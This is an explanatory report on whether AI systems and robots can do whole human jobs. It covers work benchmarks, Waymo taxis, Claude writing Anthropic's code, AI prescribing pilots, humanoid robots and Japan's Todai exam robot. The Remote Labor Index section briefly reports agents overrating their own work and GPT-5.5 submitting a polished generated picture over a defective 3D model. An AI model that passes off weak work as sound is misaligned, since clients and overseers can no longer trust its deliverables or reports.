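The models generally did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on tasks that required them to use judgement or pick up a pattern from examples. Fable 5.1 was given many examples of Epoch's style but still produced a chart with too much information, while one of Epoch's designers made a clean, simple one.

Hong and colleagues removed one task, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 can usually produce an acceptable one on the first try. Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. Removing such tasks is reasonable if the purpose is to find out what models can't do yet, but it makes the score a poor measure of Nilsson's fraction. If testers drop every task that a machine masters, the strict score will stay near zero even as machines learn to do more of the work.

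The sample is also very small and comes from a single employer. Anson Ho, a researcher at Epoch, had earlier tried to automate his own job, using an even smaller sample. AI failed all of his tasks, though he forecast that this would change by the end of the decade.

### GDPval: matching a professional on a task

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covers far more kinds of work, with tasks from 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to American GDP. The tasks are based on the work of professionals in those occupations, who had 14 years of experience on average. They cover most of the work activities that the U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics lists for the 44 occupations, though those 44 are only about a twentieth of the occupations it lists. OpenAI has published 220 of the tasks.

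One of the published tasks is for a manufacturing engineer. A factory makes trucks that wind and unwind cable in underground mines, and testing each truck takes two workers, one of whom looks after the spool. The engineer has to design a jig, a device to hold the spool, so that one worker can run the test alone. The finished work is a 3D design and a slide presentation.

The AI model gets the same request as the professional. An expert in the occupation then compares the two results without knowing which is the AI's, and the model scores if the expert prefers its result or declares a tie. Nobody has to build the jig, and the expert could prefer the model's design even if the factory would have rejected both designs.

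The best model in the first results, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6 percent of the time. Patwardhan and colleagues concluded that the best models were "approaching industry experts in deliverable quality". By December 2025 the strongest version of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had reached 74.1 percent. Two equally good professionals would each win or tie at least half the time under these rules, so this score suggests that experts preferred the model's work to a typical professional's.

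Comparisons of new models in 2026 have often used GDPval-AA, a version of GDPval run by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. An AI judge compares the models' work, and each model gets an Elo rating, as chess players do, based on its results against other models. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was still ahead of the newer and more expensive Fable 5.2 on GDPval-AA in November. These ratings reflect the judge's preferences between models and don't measure how often a model matches a professional.

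### The Remote Labor Index: getting a project accepted

The Remote Labor Index consists of whole freelance projects. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues at the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* (2025). According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, they started with 550 projects from 358 freelancers on Upwork, a website where clients hire people for individual jobs. They discarded projects that were incomplete, hard to reproduce or of poor quality, which left 240 projects from 23 of Upwork's 64 categories. Each came with the client's brief, the necessary files and the professional's finished work.

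The systems tested are agents, AI models that use tools such as a browser or a command line to carry out tasks over many steps. Three trained evaluators compare the agent's work with the professional's. The agent passes a project if a majority think that its work satisfies the brief at least as well as the professional's and that "a reasonable client" would accept it. Its automation rate is the percentage of projects it passes.

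In one project, a client wanted a new version of an existing engagement ring, with a marquise-cut stone (a long oval with pointed ends) instead of a rectangular one. The freelancer had a photograph and a table of specifications, and had to deliver a 3D model and realistic pictures of the ring in rose gold and yellow gold. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 did much better than earlier AI models, but the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* notes that Claude put little effort into the prongs that hold the stone. Claude failed the project because a client would not have accepted the ring as finished work.

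An architecture project shows why evaluators have to look closely. The client wanted a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 submitted a good-looking picture that it had made with an image generator, but the 3D model that the picture was supposed to show was misshapen and had no surface textures.

The center tried to replace its human evaluators with an AI judge. It tuned the judge on earlier models until the judge passed about 3 percent of their work, as the humans had. The judge then passed 17.9 percent of GPT-5.5's projects, compared with the humans' 6.25 percent, and 18.8 percent of Claude Opus 4.8's, compared with the humans' 8.33 percent. To inspect a design properly, the judge has to use professional software well, which is one of the things AI models are worst at. It still ranked the models in nearly the right order, which is mildly reassuring about ratings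 such as GDPval-AA's, but it was no good for estimating how much of the work a client would accept.

Human judgements are more trustworthy, though perhaps not by as much as the evaluators' high rate of agreement suggests. Scale Labs reports that they agreed 94.4 percent of the time, but when nearly every project is a failure, people can agree that often by rejecting almost everything. Agreement will be more informative now that agents pass a large share of the projects.

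Manus, the best agent at the launch in October 2025, had an automation rate of 2.5 percent, or 6 of the 240 projects. Fable 5 reached 15.8 percent in July 2026. In November Anthropic reported 41.3 percent for Fable 5.2, or 99 projects, according to *The Looming Labor Cliff* (Hinchcliffe, 2026). The next best models were Opus 5.5, at 21.3 percent, and GPT-6 Astra, at 20.8 percent. Mowshowitz thinks Fable 5.2's result alone establishes that it can do important work that AI previously could not.

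The agents have also had more support since the launch. The spending limit for a project was $30 at first. By July it was $50, or $150 for Fable 5 because it cost more to run, and agents could use over 30 professional applications for up to 24 hours. Each agent also had a critic, a second agent that examined its work as a demanding client would and sent it back for changes. The center added the critic because agents tended to overrate their own work. Because of these changes, we can't attribute the whole rise in scores to better models. The later scores are still valid, since a freelancer can also buy software and check a draft.

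Outsiders can inspect only ten of the projects. The makers keep the other 230 private so that AI companies can't train on them. Epoch AI's benchmark review *Remote Labor Index* gives the index the verdict "Not enough info".

### Why the first scores were so different

The strongest version of GPT-5.2 matched or beat professionals on 74.1 percent of GDPval's tasks, while the version tested on the Remote Labor Index completed 2.5 percent of the projects. Most of that difference must come from differences between the tests rather than between the two versions of the model.

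The results do not support the idea that the agents failed at the freelance projects because the projects were long. A GDPval task typically takes a professional about a working day, while the median freelance project takes 11.5 hours, and a few very long ones raise the average to 28.9. But when the Center for AI Safety grouped the projects by how long they took a human, the agents did no worse on the long ones. They could not do some work that is quick for a skilled person, such as transcribing music, but could finish in minutes some coding and digital art that would have taken a person hours. The pattern is rough because the agents had few successes to analyse.

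The types of file required probably matter more. Many of GDPval's tasks call for documents, spreadsheets and slides, which language models produce fairly easily. The freelance projects include animation, architecture, audio, 3D models and computer-aided design, often with several files that have to be consistent with one another. Among the failed projects that Scale Labs analysed, 45.6 percent of the submissions were amateurish, 35.7 percent were incomplete, 17.6 percent had technical problems such as corrupt or empty files, and 14.8 percent were inconsistent, for instance because a house changed from one view to the next. Some had more than one of these problems. Report writing, which is much closer to GDPval's material, was among the few things the early agents did well.

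Errors also add up over the parts of a project, as they do over the steps of a household chore. An agent that matched the professional half the time on single tasks might match the professional on all five parts of a five-task project only about 3 percent of the time.

Context explains less of the difference between these two tests. Patwardhan and colleagues found that models did better on GDPval when they had more context, and GDPval's requests tend to describe the situation and what the finished work should contain. But the freelance projects also come with a brief and all the files needed. Neither test requires the model to find out what its employer wants, as most jobs would. Epoch's test is closer to a job in this respect, because the models have to gather some of the context themselves.

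The two tests also have different standards for success. GDPval's experts say which of two anonymous pieces of work they prefer, so a model can win with a result that nobody would use, as long as the expert thinks the professional's is worse. The freelance evaluators know which work is the professional's and must judge whether a client would accept the agent's. One serious defect is enough for a client to reject an otherwise excellent project.

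The freelance standard is in one way too strict for Nilsson's purposes. The agent has to do at least as well as a professional whose work had already passed the makers' quality check. Nilsson required machines to do jobs "acceptably", and a client might accept slightly worse work, especially at a lower price. A second human freelancer would surely fail some of these comparisons too, so a score well below 100 percent could match a typical freelancer's. We don't know what a typical freelancer would score, because the published scores don't include a second freelancer's attempts.

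### How much the gap has closed

In 2025, the best initial score on GDPval was about 19 times the best initial score on the Remote Labor Index. Fable 5.2 has since scored 41.3 percent on the index, so even a perfect GDPval score would be only 2.4 times as high. The ratio has therefore fallen sharply in a little over a year, nearly all because of higher scores on the Remote Labor Index, the harder test.

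The best agent, Fable 5.2, still fails 59 percent of the projects. If the 240 projects were a random sample of similar work, its true success rate could be anywhere from about 35 to 48 percent. Hinchcliffe notes that the leading score has doubled roughly every three months but warns against projecting this to 2030. That pace can't continue for long, because one more doubling would bring the score to 83 percent and the next would take it past 100.

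Better computer use is one plausible reason for the rise. The Center for AI Safety thought operating graphical software was among agents' weakest skills. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6 percent on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, taking about 40 minutes per task, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7 percent and took about 75 minutes.

Fable 5.2 completed 99 freelance projects but fell short of Epoch's standard in the same month. The freelance projects were deliberately self-contained, while Epoch's tasks depend more on the organisation's habits and on judgement about what is worth doing. Epoch also applies a different standard, which is whether it can hand a task over to AI. An employer can't do that with a system that gets the work right four times in ten, because somebody would have to check every result and redo most of them.

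### Sampling the most valuable work

*Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, by Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) of the research firm SemiAnalysis, presents results from a benchmark released in November. Its 206 tasks, which fourteen specialised data companies helped make, cover 11 fields, including chip design, law, finance, biology and research on improving AI itself. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall, despite being bad at software engineering.

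Kan and colleagues think GDPval was wrong to choose its fields by their share of GDP. They argue that AI affects some kinds of work much more than others and that many tasks aren't worth the price of a model like Fable 5.2, so anyone tracking the best models should look at the fields where those models will have the most impact. GDPx therefore omits government and real estate.

This is a sensible way to decide which model to buy, but it does not suit the employment test, because Nilsson wanted to know the fraction of all jobs that machines can do. A sample of only the most promising fields would overstate that fraction if AI does better in them than elsewhere, or understate it if they are also the most difficult. GDPval's 44 occupations are a better starting point for an estimate, even though its standard for success is looser.

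### What the samples leave out

All four tests are limited to work on a computer. That excludes most of Nilsson's sample, since 15 of his 22 jobs need a body for at least part of the work. Nobody running the tests claims that they cover physical work. Scale Labs states that the index excludes physical labour and doesn't represent the whole digital economy. Hinchcliffe stresses that Fable 5.2's score does not mean that 41.3 percent of the world's jobs will disappear.

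The tests also involve little contact with colleagues or clients. The Remote Labor Index excludes work that requires direct contact with a client, such as tutoring and customer service. Even in the remaining projects, the human freelancer could presumably have asked the client about an unclear sentence in the brief, while the agent has to guess. Scale AI defends the choice of freelance work by saying it gives "the clearest possible view" of what agents can do on their own. That is true, but choosing work that can be done alone also makes the sample unrepresentative, because paralegals and receptionists, for example, spend much of the day dealing with people who haven't written a brief.

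Learning on the job is a more serious omission for Nilsson's test, because he wanted machines that people could teach. Epoch gave its models about the same context as a new employee would get, but expected professional-quality work at the first attempt. Many new employees would fail that too, but their managers would explain what was wrong, and by the third chart they would probably have learned Epoch's style. To find out whether a model can do the same, Epoch would have to correct it and then give it a different chart to make. The critic in the Remote Labor Index helps an agent revise a single project, but a high automation rate doesn't show that the agent improved from one project to the next.

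Tests on samples of paid work also leave out responsibility for errors. An engineer whose jig injures someone may have to answer for it, and a researcher who publishes a false finding has to correct it. In these tests, a serious mistake counts as one failed task, just as a dull slide presentation might. The Remote Labor Index excludes work that takes a long time to evaluate, such as improving a website's position in search results, so it can't detect mistakes that show up only months later.

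Patwardhan and colleagues at OpenAI also analysed whether a model could do GDPval's tasks faster and more cheaply than an expert if a person oversaw its work. With this oversight, a professional can catch the mistakes and take responsibility for the result. Most companies may well use these models this way, but that wouldn't pass the employment test, because the person is still doing part of the job.

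Work that nobody writes down is the hardest to sample. A good meeting planner notices that two speakers dislike each other and seats them apart. A financial examiner may spot something odd in an account that nobody asked about. Such work rarely starts with a brief or produces a file, so professionals asked for examples of their work would be unlikely to submit it. GDPval's coverage of official work activities doesn't solve this, since those lists also include only what somebody thought to write down. Epoch could at least ask its staff which parts of their week its 11 tasks had missed.

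## Whole jobs done by AI systems and robots

A machine that works for paying customers has to handle the parts of a job that nobody writes down, as well as the parts that would make a good test task. Machines now do much of the work of driving taxis, writing software, issuing certain prescriptions, packing, and cleaning. They vary enormously in how much human help they need and in the range of other work they could do.

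### Driving a taxi

Waymo, which grew out of Google's self-driving car project, carries passengers in driverless cars. In September 2026 its service reached 14 cities (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). It completed 1,528,823 rides in California that month, about 51,000 a day, according to state regulator figures analysed in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). The national total is less certain because Waymo keeps its fleet sizes secret, but *4 Million Trips Per Month?* (Herger, 2026) tentatively suggests 4 million rides a month.

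Waymo's cars still get help from people when they get stuck. Between July and September, remote staff helped them 161,824 times in California, or about 4 times per 100 rides. Passengers probably saw fewer cases than that, because the cars were empty for nearly half of their miles. The cars needed help 4.9 times per 1,000 miles and the average ride was 4.25 miles, so a passenger would see it on roughly 2 rides in 100 if empty and occupied cars get stuck equally often.

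This takes far less human work than driving. There were about 73 such stops an hour across the state. If each took five minutes, about six people would be busy at any moment, though Waymo would need more at peak times. Human drivers doing 20 trips a shift would need more than 2,000 shifts a day to carry the same passengers. The cars also drive fairly safely by the regulator's count, which includes even minor contact. Hubbard reports 6.0 collisions per million miles, the lowest rate in the seven quarters of comparable data.

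Still, Waymo's cars can't yet do everything that a city's taxi drivers do. The company took them off freeways for more than two months in 2026 and began returning them at the end of July. According to Waymo's *From the road* (2026), the company carried nearly 150,000 people from a waiting list in Dallas before it opened the service to everyone in August, and it still had to test the cars on the city's freeways without a driver before it could offer those routes. A human driver who moved to Dallas could take the freeway on the first day. Waymo opened its service to everyone in San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa in October. Some of this caution is due to safety and regulation, so a slow rollout doesn't prove that the software struggles in each new city.

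In a 2013 MIRI article, Muehlhauser used Google's self-driving car as an example of a special-purpose system that could do a demanding job. The car was special-purpose because it relied on detailed maps that Google had made in advance. A human taxi driver learns a new city by driving around it, and can also learn to repair engines or run a hotel. With some new engineering, Waymo's system might be able to drive a delivery van, but it cannot learn to run a hotel. If driving a taxi had been one of the proposed tests of general intelligence, Waymo's cars would have passed it without being generally intelligent.

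Rivière and Denain say one reason driving was easier to automate than housework is that small errors of position are acceptable in navigation but not in handling objects. A robot that is 10 centimetres off can still cross a room, but it can't pick up a glass.

### Writing software

Anthropic's model Claude wrote 80 percent of the company's code in June 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. By September it wrote over 90 percent, according to a securities filing that the news site Infobae covered in October. Anthropic judged Claude's code somewhat worse than human code in late 2025 and roughly equal by June 2026, according to a passage quoted in BeInCrypto's *Anthropic Admits AI Is Learning to Build Better AI Faster Than Expected*.

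Engineers at Anthropic now spend more of their time telling Claude what to do and reviewing the results. In the third quarter of 2026, each engineer contributed, on average, over 45 times as much code a day as in 2024. But according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), the company said in August that AI made its research significantly faster, but that it didn't yet believe the work was going twice as fast as it would without AI.

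These figures are compatible, because writing code is only part of the work. If it takes a share c of the time and AI makes it s times faster, the whole job speeds up by

1 / ((1 − c) + c/s)

If coding took 40 percent of a researcher's time, even instant coding would make the whole job only 1.67 times as fast. People would still have to choose experiments, wait for them to run and work out what the results mean. They also probably wouldn't have bothered to write some of the extra code by hand.

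Claude has also begun to take over some of these other parts. In August 2026 it led 26 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*), up from under 1 percent in February. Anthropic estimated both shares using ratings from its own models, and people supervised the work that Claude led.

Anthropic also tested Claude's judgement by showing it real research sessions, cut off just before the researcher made a bad decision. The best model picked a better next step 64 percent of the time in April 2026, up from 51 percent for an older model in November 2025. The test used only moments when the researcher had chosen badly, so it doesn't show how often Claude would have gone wrong where the researcher was right.

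In June, Anthropic said that Claude had not yet shown the taste to choose which problems matter most. In an essay excerpted by the blogger skybrian, the company imagined people setting the direction, which it estimated at less than a tenth of the work, and leaving the rest to Claude. Claude would then be doing nearly all of a programmer's job as it was in 2005, and the person's job would be closer to a manager's.

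Claude, unlike the taxi, can also do other jobs. In the tests on samples of paid work, models from the same family designed jewellery and made charts for researchers, with uneven results but no new engineering for each trade. Both systems do most of one demanding job, but only Claude's success is much evidence of general ability.

### Prescribing

Nilsson's test requires a machine to do a job "acceptably", so somebody has to decide what counts as acceptable. Utah has had to decide this for AI systems that prescribe drugs. One company's AI already renews prescriptions for nearly 200 common medications for chronic conditions. In October 2026 a second pilot began, in which an AI from the company Nolla Health issues new prescriptions for acne without a doctor's visit, according to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* in the trade publication Becker's Hospital Review.

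The acne system can choose only from a short list of treatments that patients put on their skin. Physicians check its work in three stages:

- For the first 100 patients, a physician approves every prescription before it takes effect.
- Up to the 500th patient, a physician reviews the decisions afterwards.
- After that, a physician checks a weekly sample.

A clinic might treat a new employee in much the same way. If the physicians find no errors in the first 100 prescriptions, the true error rate is probably below 3 percent, since a system with a higher rate would get through 100 cases without a mistake less than 5 percent of the time. After 500 cases without an error, the limit falls to about 0.6 percent. A harmful mistake that happens once in 5,000 patients would probably not have appeared by then, which is presumably one reason to keep checking a sample. How many errors are too many depends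 on how bad they are and how often human doctors make them.

A short list of mild treatments makes this decision much easier, because a poor choice of acne cream rarely does lasting damage. The AI that renews prescriptions has a different advantage, because a doctor has already made the diagnosis and chosen the drug. In both pilots, the machine does everything the patient would otherwise have needed a doctor for on that occasion, but this is a small part of a doctor's job. Doctors still examine patients, handle unusual cases and take responsibility for the treatment.

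Neither pilot shows whether the system could do other work. Nolla's AI is allowed to prescribe only the drugs on the short list, though it may be capable of more. The employment test measures capability, so a regulator's caution shouldn't count against a machine. But there will be no evidence that the AI can prescribe other drugs until somebody lets it try or tests it on old cases.

### Packing parts and cleaning homes

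In November 2026 Google DeepMind announced Gemini Robotics 2.5, a new model for controlling robots. In a proof of concept, a humanoid robot running the company's models picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines and succeeded 96 percent of the time. Hand packer is one of the jobs on Nilsson's list, so this is unusually direct evidence about the employment test. But 96 percent is probably not enough for a factory. If it means 96 parts in every 100, a robot given 500 parts in a shift would fail on about 20, and someone else would have to handle them.

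Rivière and Denain describe Vulcan, a fixed robot arm in Amazon's warehouses that handles items ranging from books to bags of sweets at close to human speed and calls a person when it can't handle an item. Based on interviews with roboticists, they estimate that such warehouse robots are over 99 percent reliable. But Vulcan can hardly move from its place and works in an area without people. A humanoid that sorted packages for an hour was less reliable, with about 95 percent accuracy, and took roughly four times as long as a worker.

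For now, the machines that come closest to doing a packer's job are narrow, and the humanoids that might eventually learn other jobs are worse at packing. CBS News' *Are humanoid robots ready to scrub your kitchen* reports a Barclays estimate that companies deployed 15,000 humanoids in 2025, nine-tenths of them in industry. Many of these do only one thing. At a robotics conference in May 2026, Chris Matthieu of the camera maker RealSense said that most humanoids either had a person controlling them or followed "very specific paths and chores". TechCentral.ie's *Robots can pour cocktails and run marathons* (2026), which quotes him, describes the use of humanoids at Hyundai and BMW as trials.

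Robots already clean homes for pay, but with human help. *Can a humanoid robot clean your house?* (Frandino, Reuters, October 2026) describes a company's bet that humanoids can cope with cluttered, unpredictable homes where earlier automation struggled. San Francisco has at least two paid robot cleaning services. Tau Robotics began taking bookings in July at $30 an hour, and Gatsby charges $150 a visit. Both use teleoperation. Gatsby's operators can take over the harder parts of a job, according to Geekspin's *The Jetsons future is here, robots will clean your home for $150*.

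Tau's chief executive, Alex Koch, told ABC News (*San Francisco company offers cleaning service using humanoid robots*, 2026) that current AI can't fully control a humanoid, so a person operates each robot from a central location with some help from AI. He told CBS News that the robot doesn't know where to vacuum and can't climb stairs by itself. By November the company said that the robot could vacuum and mop without help. To make a bed or fold laundry, a human pilot still performs the movements and the robot copies them.

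Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) describes what happened when an MIT Technology Review reporter hired the service. On the first visit, the robot struggled with the front stairs, stalled repeatedly and left before the hour was up. Tau blamed overheating in the remote operator's equipment. The second visit went better, although the robot left taps dripping and knocked things over. Tau had done only a couple of hundred cleanings by then. PYMNTS's *$30 an Hour Buys a Robot Housekeeper in San Francisco* notes that Tau's robots won't use ladders or touch medication or cash, and that an adult has to stay at home throughout.

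A job that a person does through a robot doesn't count towards Nilsson's fraction, even if the customer gets a clean floor. Waymo's staff help a taxi about once every 200 miles, while a Tau operator may have to work for most of a visit. Tau uses recordings of these visits to train models that it hopes will replace its operators, which Koch estimates will happen in 2028 or 2029. Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, thinks robots will need another decade before they can clean homes effectively. Tau's experience so far seems closer to Goldberg's view, though robots improved a good deal in 2026 at working in homes they hadn't seen before.

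### Why employment and pay are weak evidence

The number of people in a job is a poor guide to what machines can do, as with cash machines and bank tellers. Taxi drivers keep working in cities that Waymo doesn't serve, however well its cars drive. A cheap machine may also attract new customers instead of taking them from human workers. Koch says that many of Tau's first customers had no regular cleaner, so the service "mainly just makes the market bigger". If that is right, even a perfect cleaning robot might put few cleaners out of work at first.

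Employment can also fall when no machine has learned the job. A supermarket that puts in self-checkout tills needs fewer cashiers because customers do the cashiers' work. Davis makes the similar point that a new technology often changes the whole process instead of doing what people did. If Tau grew and its teleoperated robots took work from ordinary cleaners, official figures would show fewer cleaners, even though people in an operations centre were still doing much of the cleaning. Employers may also stop hiring because of a recession, or because they expect AI to be able to do the work next year.

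Pay is no easier to interpret, because wages could rise or fall with the same AI system. If programmers' wages rise after AI takes over most of the coding, the remaining work may require rarer skills, or cheaper software may have increased demand for that work. If wages fall, AI may be doing the difficult parts, or there may be more graduates than jobs.

### How many of Nilsson's 22 jobs?

A reasonable standard is that a machine can do a job if it could do all the work acceptably, with about as much training and supervision as an ordinary employee gets. Laws, prices and customers' preferences don't affect whether a machine meets this standard. Nobody has tested a machine against it in all 22 jobs, so the odds below are judgements based on evidence from similar work.

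| Job | Chance that a machine can do all of it now | Main reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Proofreader | 90% | Queries that need knowledge of the author or publisher |
| Computer programmer | 80% | Working out what people want the program to do |
| Hand packer and packager | 50% | Awkward items, and moving between workplaces |
| Receptionist | 50% | Visitors, deliveries and anything else that needs a body |
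| Paralegal | 40% | Keeping track of a case for months, and dealing with clients |
| Marriage and family counselor | 30% | Little evidence on long courses of counselling, or on emergencies |
| Financial examiner | 20% | Noticing problems that nobody asked about |
| Geographer | 20% | Fieldwork, and choosing worthwhile questions |
| Tour guide and escort | 20% | Looking after a group in person |

These chances add up to an expected 4 jobs. The other 13 might add half a job between them, so the estimate is 4 or 5 out of 22, or about 20 percent. Anything from 2 to 7 seems plausible.

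Most of those 13 jobs require a body. A maid has to make beds as well as vacuum. A restaurant dishwasher has to handle cutlery and burnt pans, and when Rivière and Denain surveyed the field in early 2026, no robot had cleaned a whole kitchen from start to finish. They found some progress in assembly. The Chinese battery maker CATL uses humanoids to plug connectors into battery packs, by its own account at human speed and with 99 percent reliability. But an engine assembler does many other things, and assembly in general remained hard for robots. Home health aides, roofers' helpers and small engine repairers are even less likely to be replaced, because their work combines strength or delicate handling with a different setting every day. Lodging managers and meeting planners do a lot of desk work, but they also have to be on site when something goes wrong.

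The estimate for programmers depends on what the job includes. Writing code to someone else's specification is close to what Claude already does at Anthropic, where people review its code as they would a colleague's. If the job also includes deciding what to build, an estimate of 50 percent might be fairer than 80 percent.

A score that gave credit for tasks within a job would be much higher than 20 percent. Anthropic calculates a similar score in its Economic Index by weighting the tasks in each occupation by their importance and by how often Claude succeeds at them. On that measure, Claude can do large parts of some jobs, such as data entry and database design. All seven desk jobs on Nilsson's list would probably score well, and the lodging manager's job would get some credit for tasks such as writing letters.

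The 22 jobs don't include taxi driver, perhaps the clearest case of a whole job that a machine now does. Adding it would raise the estimate by about 3 percentage points, which shows how much the result from a short list depends on who picked the jobs. The addition would matter less if the machine had to be a single, teachable system, as Nilsson wanted, because a taxi's software can't do any of the other jobs. One language model could attempt every job in the table except the packer's, so restricting the test to that model would lower the expected total from those nine jobs only from 4 to 3.5.

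## The robot college student test and university examinations

Several desk jobs on Nilsson's list, such as financial examiner and geographer, normally require a university degree. In the robot college student test, which Ben Goertzel proposed in New Scientist in 2012, the machine has to earn the degree itself. As quoted by MIRI, the robot must "enrol in a human university and take classes in the same way as humans". If it gets its degree, Goertzel would consider it an artificial general intelligence.

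### Exams, courses or enrolment

People can take Goertzel's sentence in at least three ways, listed here from the easiest to the strictest:

- **Examinations:** the machine answers the questions that students get and earns a passing mark.
- **Courses:** it also does the rest of the work, such as laboratory sessions and term-long projects.
- **Enrolment:** a university admits it as a student, and it attends classes and graduates under the same rules as everyone else.

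Goertzel clearly meant the robot to enrol, since he wanted it to take classes as humans do. But examinations are much easier to try on a machine than whole courses or enrolment, because researchers need only the question papers and someone to mark the answers.

### A classroom test that measures learning

In the same year, Goertzel published a school version of the idea with Adams and other colleagues. It places an agent in a real high-school classroom. The class sees the agent on a big screen, as an avatar in a simple virtual copy of the room. The agent gets the textbook in electronic form and doesn't have to see, keep its balance or recognise speech. Equipment does that work or, where the equipment isn't good enough, staff do it without the students' knowledge.

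The marking is more demanding than in an ordinary exam. The examiners assess how the agent solves problems as well as whether its answers are right. They survey the students about its social behaviour and may check whether its presence helps or harms the students' learning.

In one sample task, the agent starts with a few basic concepts, such as number, variable and function. It then has to work through a textbook from simple problems to advanced ones, solving them with the book's own techniques. Unlike a final exam, this measures progress. A language model trained on many mathematics books might solve the last chapter's problems at the start, and the examiners would learn nothing about its ability to learn. To test a current model this way, they would need a textbook on a subject it didn't already know.

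The hidden staff are a weak point because someone who tells the agent what a student's gesture means has already done some of the understanding for it. Such help is less necessary now that models can process images directly, as they did in the Japanese exams of 2026.

### A robot for the University of Tokyo

Japan's attempt to get a machine into university began before Goertzel proposed his test. Noriko Arai, a mathematical logician, had written a book predicting that AI would take people's jobs, but it sold few copies. On a podcast from the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM, 2023), she recalled that when a lift door opened just before Christmas 2010, she impulsively asked the young AI researcher inside whether AI could pass the university entrance exams.

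Japan's National Institute of Informatics (NII) launched the Todai Robot Project in 2011. "Todai" is short for the University of Tokyo. NII wanted its system to get a high score on the national entrance test by 2016 and pass the University of Tokyo's own exam in 2021. Noriko Arai, the NII mathematician who led the project, also wanted to find out which intellectual skills would still give people an advantage over machines.

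Arai and Matsuzaki's *The impact of A.I. on education* (2014) describes the university's two-stage admission process. Applicants needed about 80 percent on the national multiple-choice test, which covered seven subjects, and then took written papers in four. More than half a million school-leavers took the national test each year, and the university admitted the top 0.5 percent.

IBM's Watson had recently won *Jeopardy!* by finding facts, but fewer than a tenth of the questions in the national test asked only for a fact. In subjects such as world history, over three-quarters asked whether statements were true or false. To answer these, a program has to infer, for example, that Yasunari Kawabata wrote the novel *Snow Country* if the source says he won the Nobel Prize for it, but not if it says only that he criticised the book. Matching words isn't enough, because the two sentences may share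 nearly all their important words.

One method got round this by turning each statement into *Jeopardy!*-style questions. For instance, a program can replace a name in the statement with a blank, search for what belongs there, and mark the statement false if it finds a different name. The method was right 65 percent of the time when it used Watson's software to search.

In 2013 the robot scored 387 out of 900 on a mock national test, below the student average of 459.5. The cram school that supplied the test still judged the score good enough to get into 404 of Japan's 744 private universities. The robot did better in 2015 and 2016, on mock tests from another company. The scores in the table come from NII's announcement of the results, *センター試験模試 6 科目で偏差値 50 以上* (2016).

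| Subject (maximum) | 2015 score | 2016 score | 2016 student average | 2016 deviation value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese (200) | 90 | 96 | 96.8 | 49.7 |
| Mathematics IA (100) | 75 | 70 | 54.4 | 57.8 |
| Mathematics IIB (100) | 77 | 59 | 46.5 | 55.5 |
| English, written (200) | 80 | 95 | 92.9 | 50.5 |
| English, listening (50) | 16 | 14 | 26.3 | 36.2 |
| Physics (100) | 42 | 62 | 45.8 | 59.0 |
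| Japanese history (100) | 55 | 52 | 47.3 | 52.9 |
| World history (100) | 76 | 77 | 44.8 | 66.3 |
| Total (950) | 511 | 525 | 454.8 | 57.1 |

The deviation value is a Japanese way of comparing a student with everyone else who took the test:

deviation value = 50 + 10 × (score − average) / standard deviation

The robot's standardized score of 57.1 was 0.71 standard deviations above the average. If the scores followed a bell curve, it beat about three-quarters of the students. Its score gave it at least an 80 percent chance of admission to some department at each of 535 of Japan's 756 universities. But its raw score of 525 out of 950 was 55 percent, far below the 80 percent that the University of Tokyo required.

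### Help from people, and from many programs

People helped the robot reach its total by translating the physics questions into a form it could process and correcting some of its interpretations of the mathematics questions. Without the corrections, it would have scored 43 on each mathematics paper and 482 in total, which would still have been above average. If it had also scored nothing in physics, its total would have been 420.

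These scores also came from several systems. Universities and companies formed separate teams for the different subjects, and NII credited the robot with the best team's result in each. The world-history program couldn't have attempted the physics paper, so the robot was close to Muehlhauser's "Kludge AI". If the test had been admission to an ordinary Japanese university, the robot would have passed without having general intelligence.

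Its best result was 80 out of 120 on a written mathematics paper modelled on the University of Tokyo's, on which the average student scored 30.8. It answered four of the six questions perfectly and left the other two blank, and nobody helped it after typing in the questions. The score put it in the top 1 percent, according to Study International's *If robots can read and write better than us* (2017).

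Fujitsu (2016), whose laboratory worked on the mathematics, describes the main technique, quantifier elimination. Suppose that a question asks for which values of k the line y = x + k meets the curve y = x². The program first analyses the grammar of the sentences and turns them into a formal statement:

there is a real number x such that x² = x + k

It then removes x by algebra, leaving an equivalent condition on k alone, here k ≥ −1/4. The same procedure solves many school problems in geometry and algebra. It doesn't work directly on problems with sines and cosines, but the team found a way to convert the common types, which was one reason for the big improvement in 2016.

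On the written world history paper, the robot scored 9 out of 20 for one-word answers but only 3 out of 20 for an essay of up to 540 characters. The average student scored only 4.6 on the essay, and these students were stronger than the national average because they were preparing for the University of Tokyo. Still, the robot was below average at writing about history, though it was far above average on multiple-choice history questions.

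### Why Arai thought it couldn't read

In 2016 the team gave up trying to get the robot into the University of Tokyo. Business Standard's *Japanese robot flunks top university entry exam* quotes Arai as saying they would now develop the robot's existing strengths for use in industry. In a TED talk the next year, she said she was alarmed that a robot that "could not read or understand" had outperformed thousands of schoolchildren.

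Her explanation, in the subtitles reposted by VoiceTube, is that a machine answers a factual question roughly as a person uses a search engine, by picking keywords and finding the highest-ranked page. The person then reads the page, but in her view neither Watson nor her own robot could do that. She and Matsuzaki had already found that the robot's 2013 mistakes came on problems that required deep reading, common sense or an understanding of the situation.

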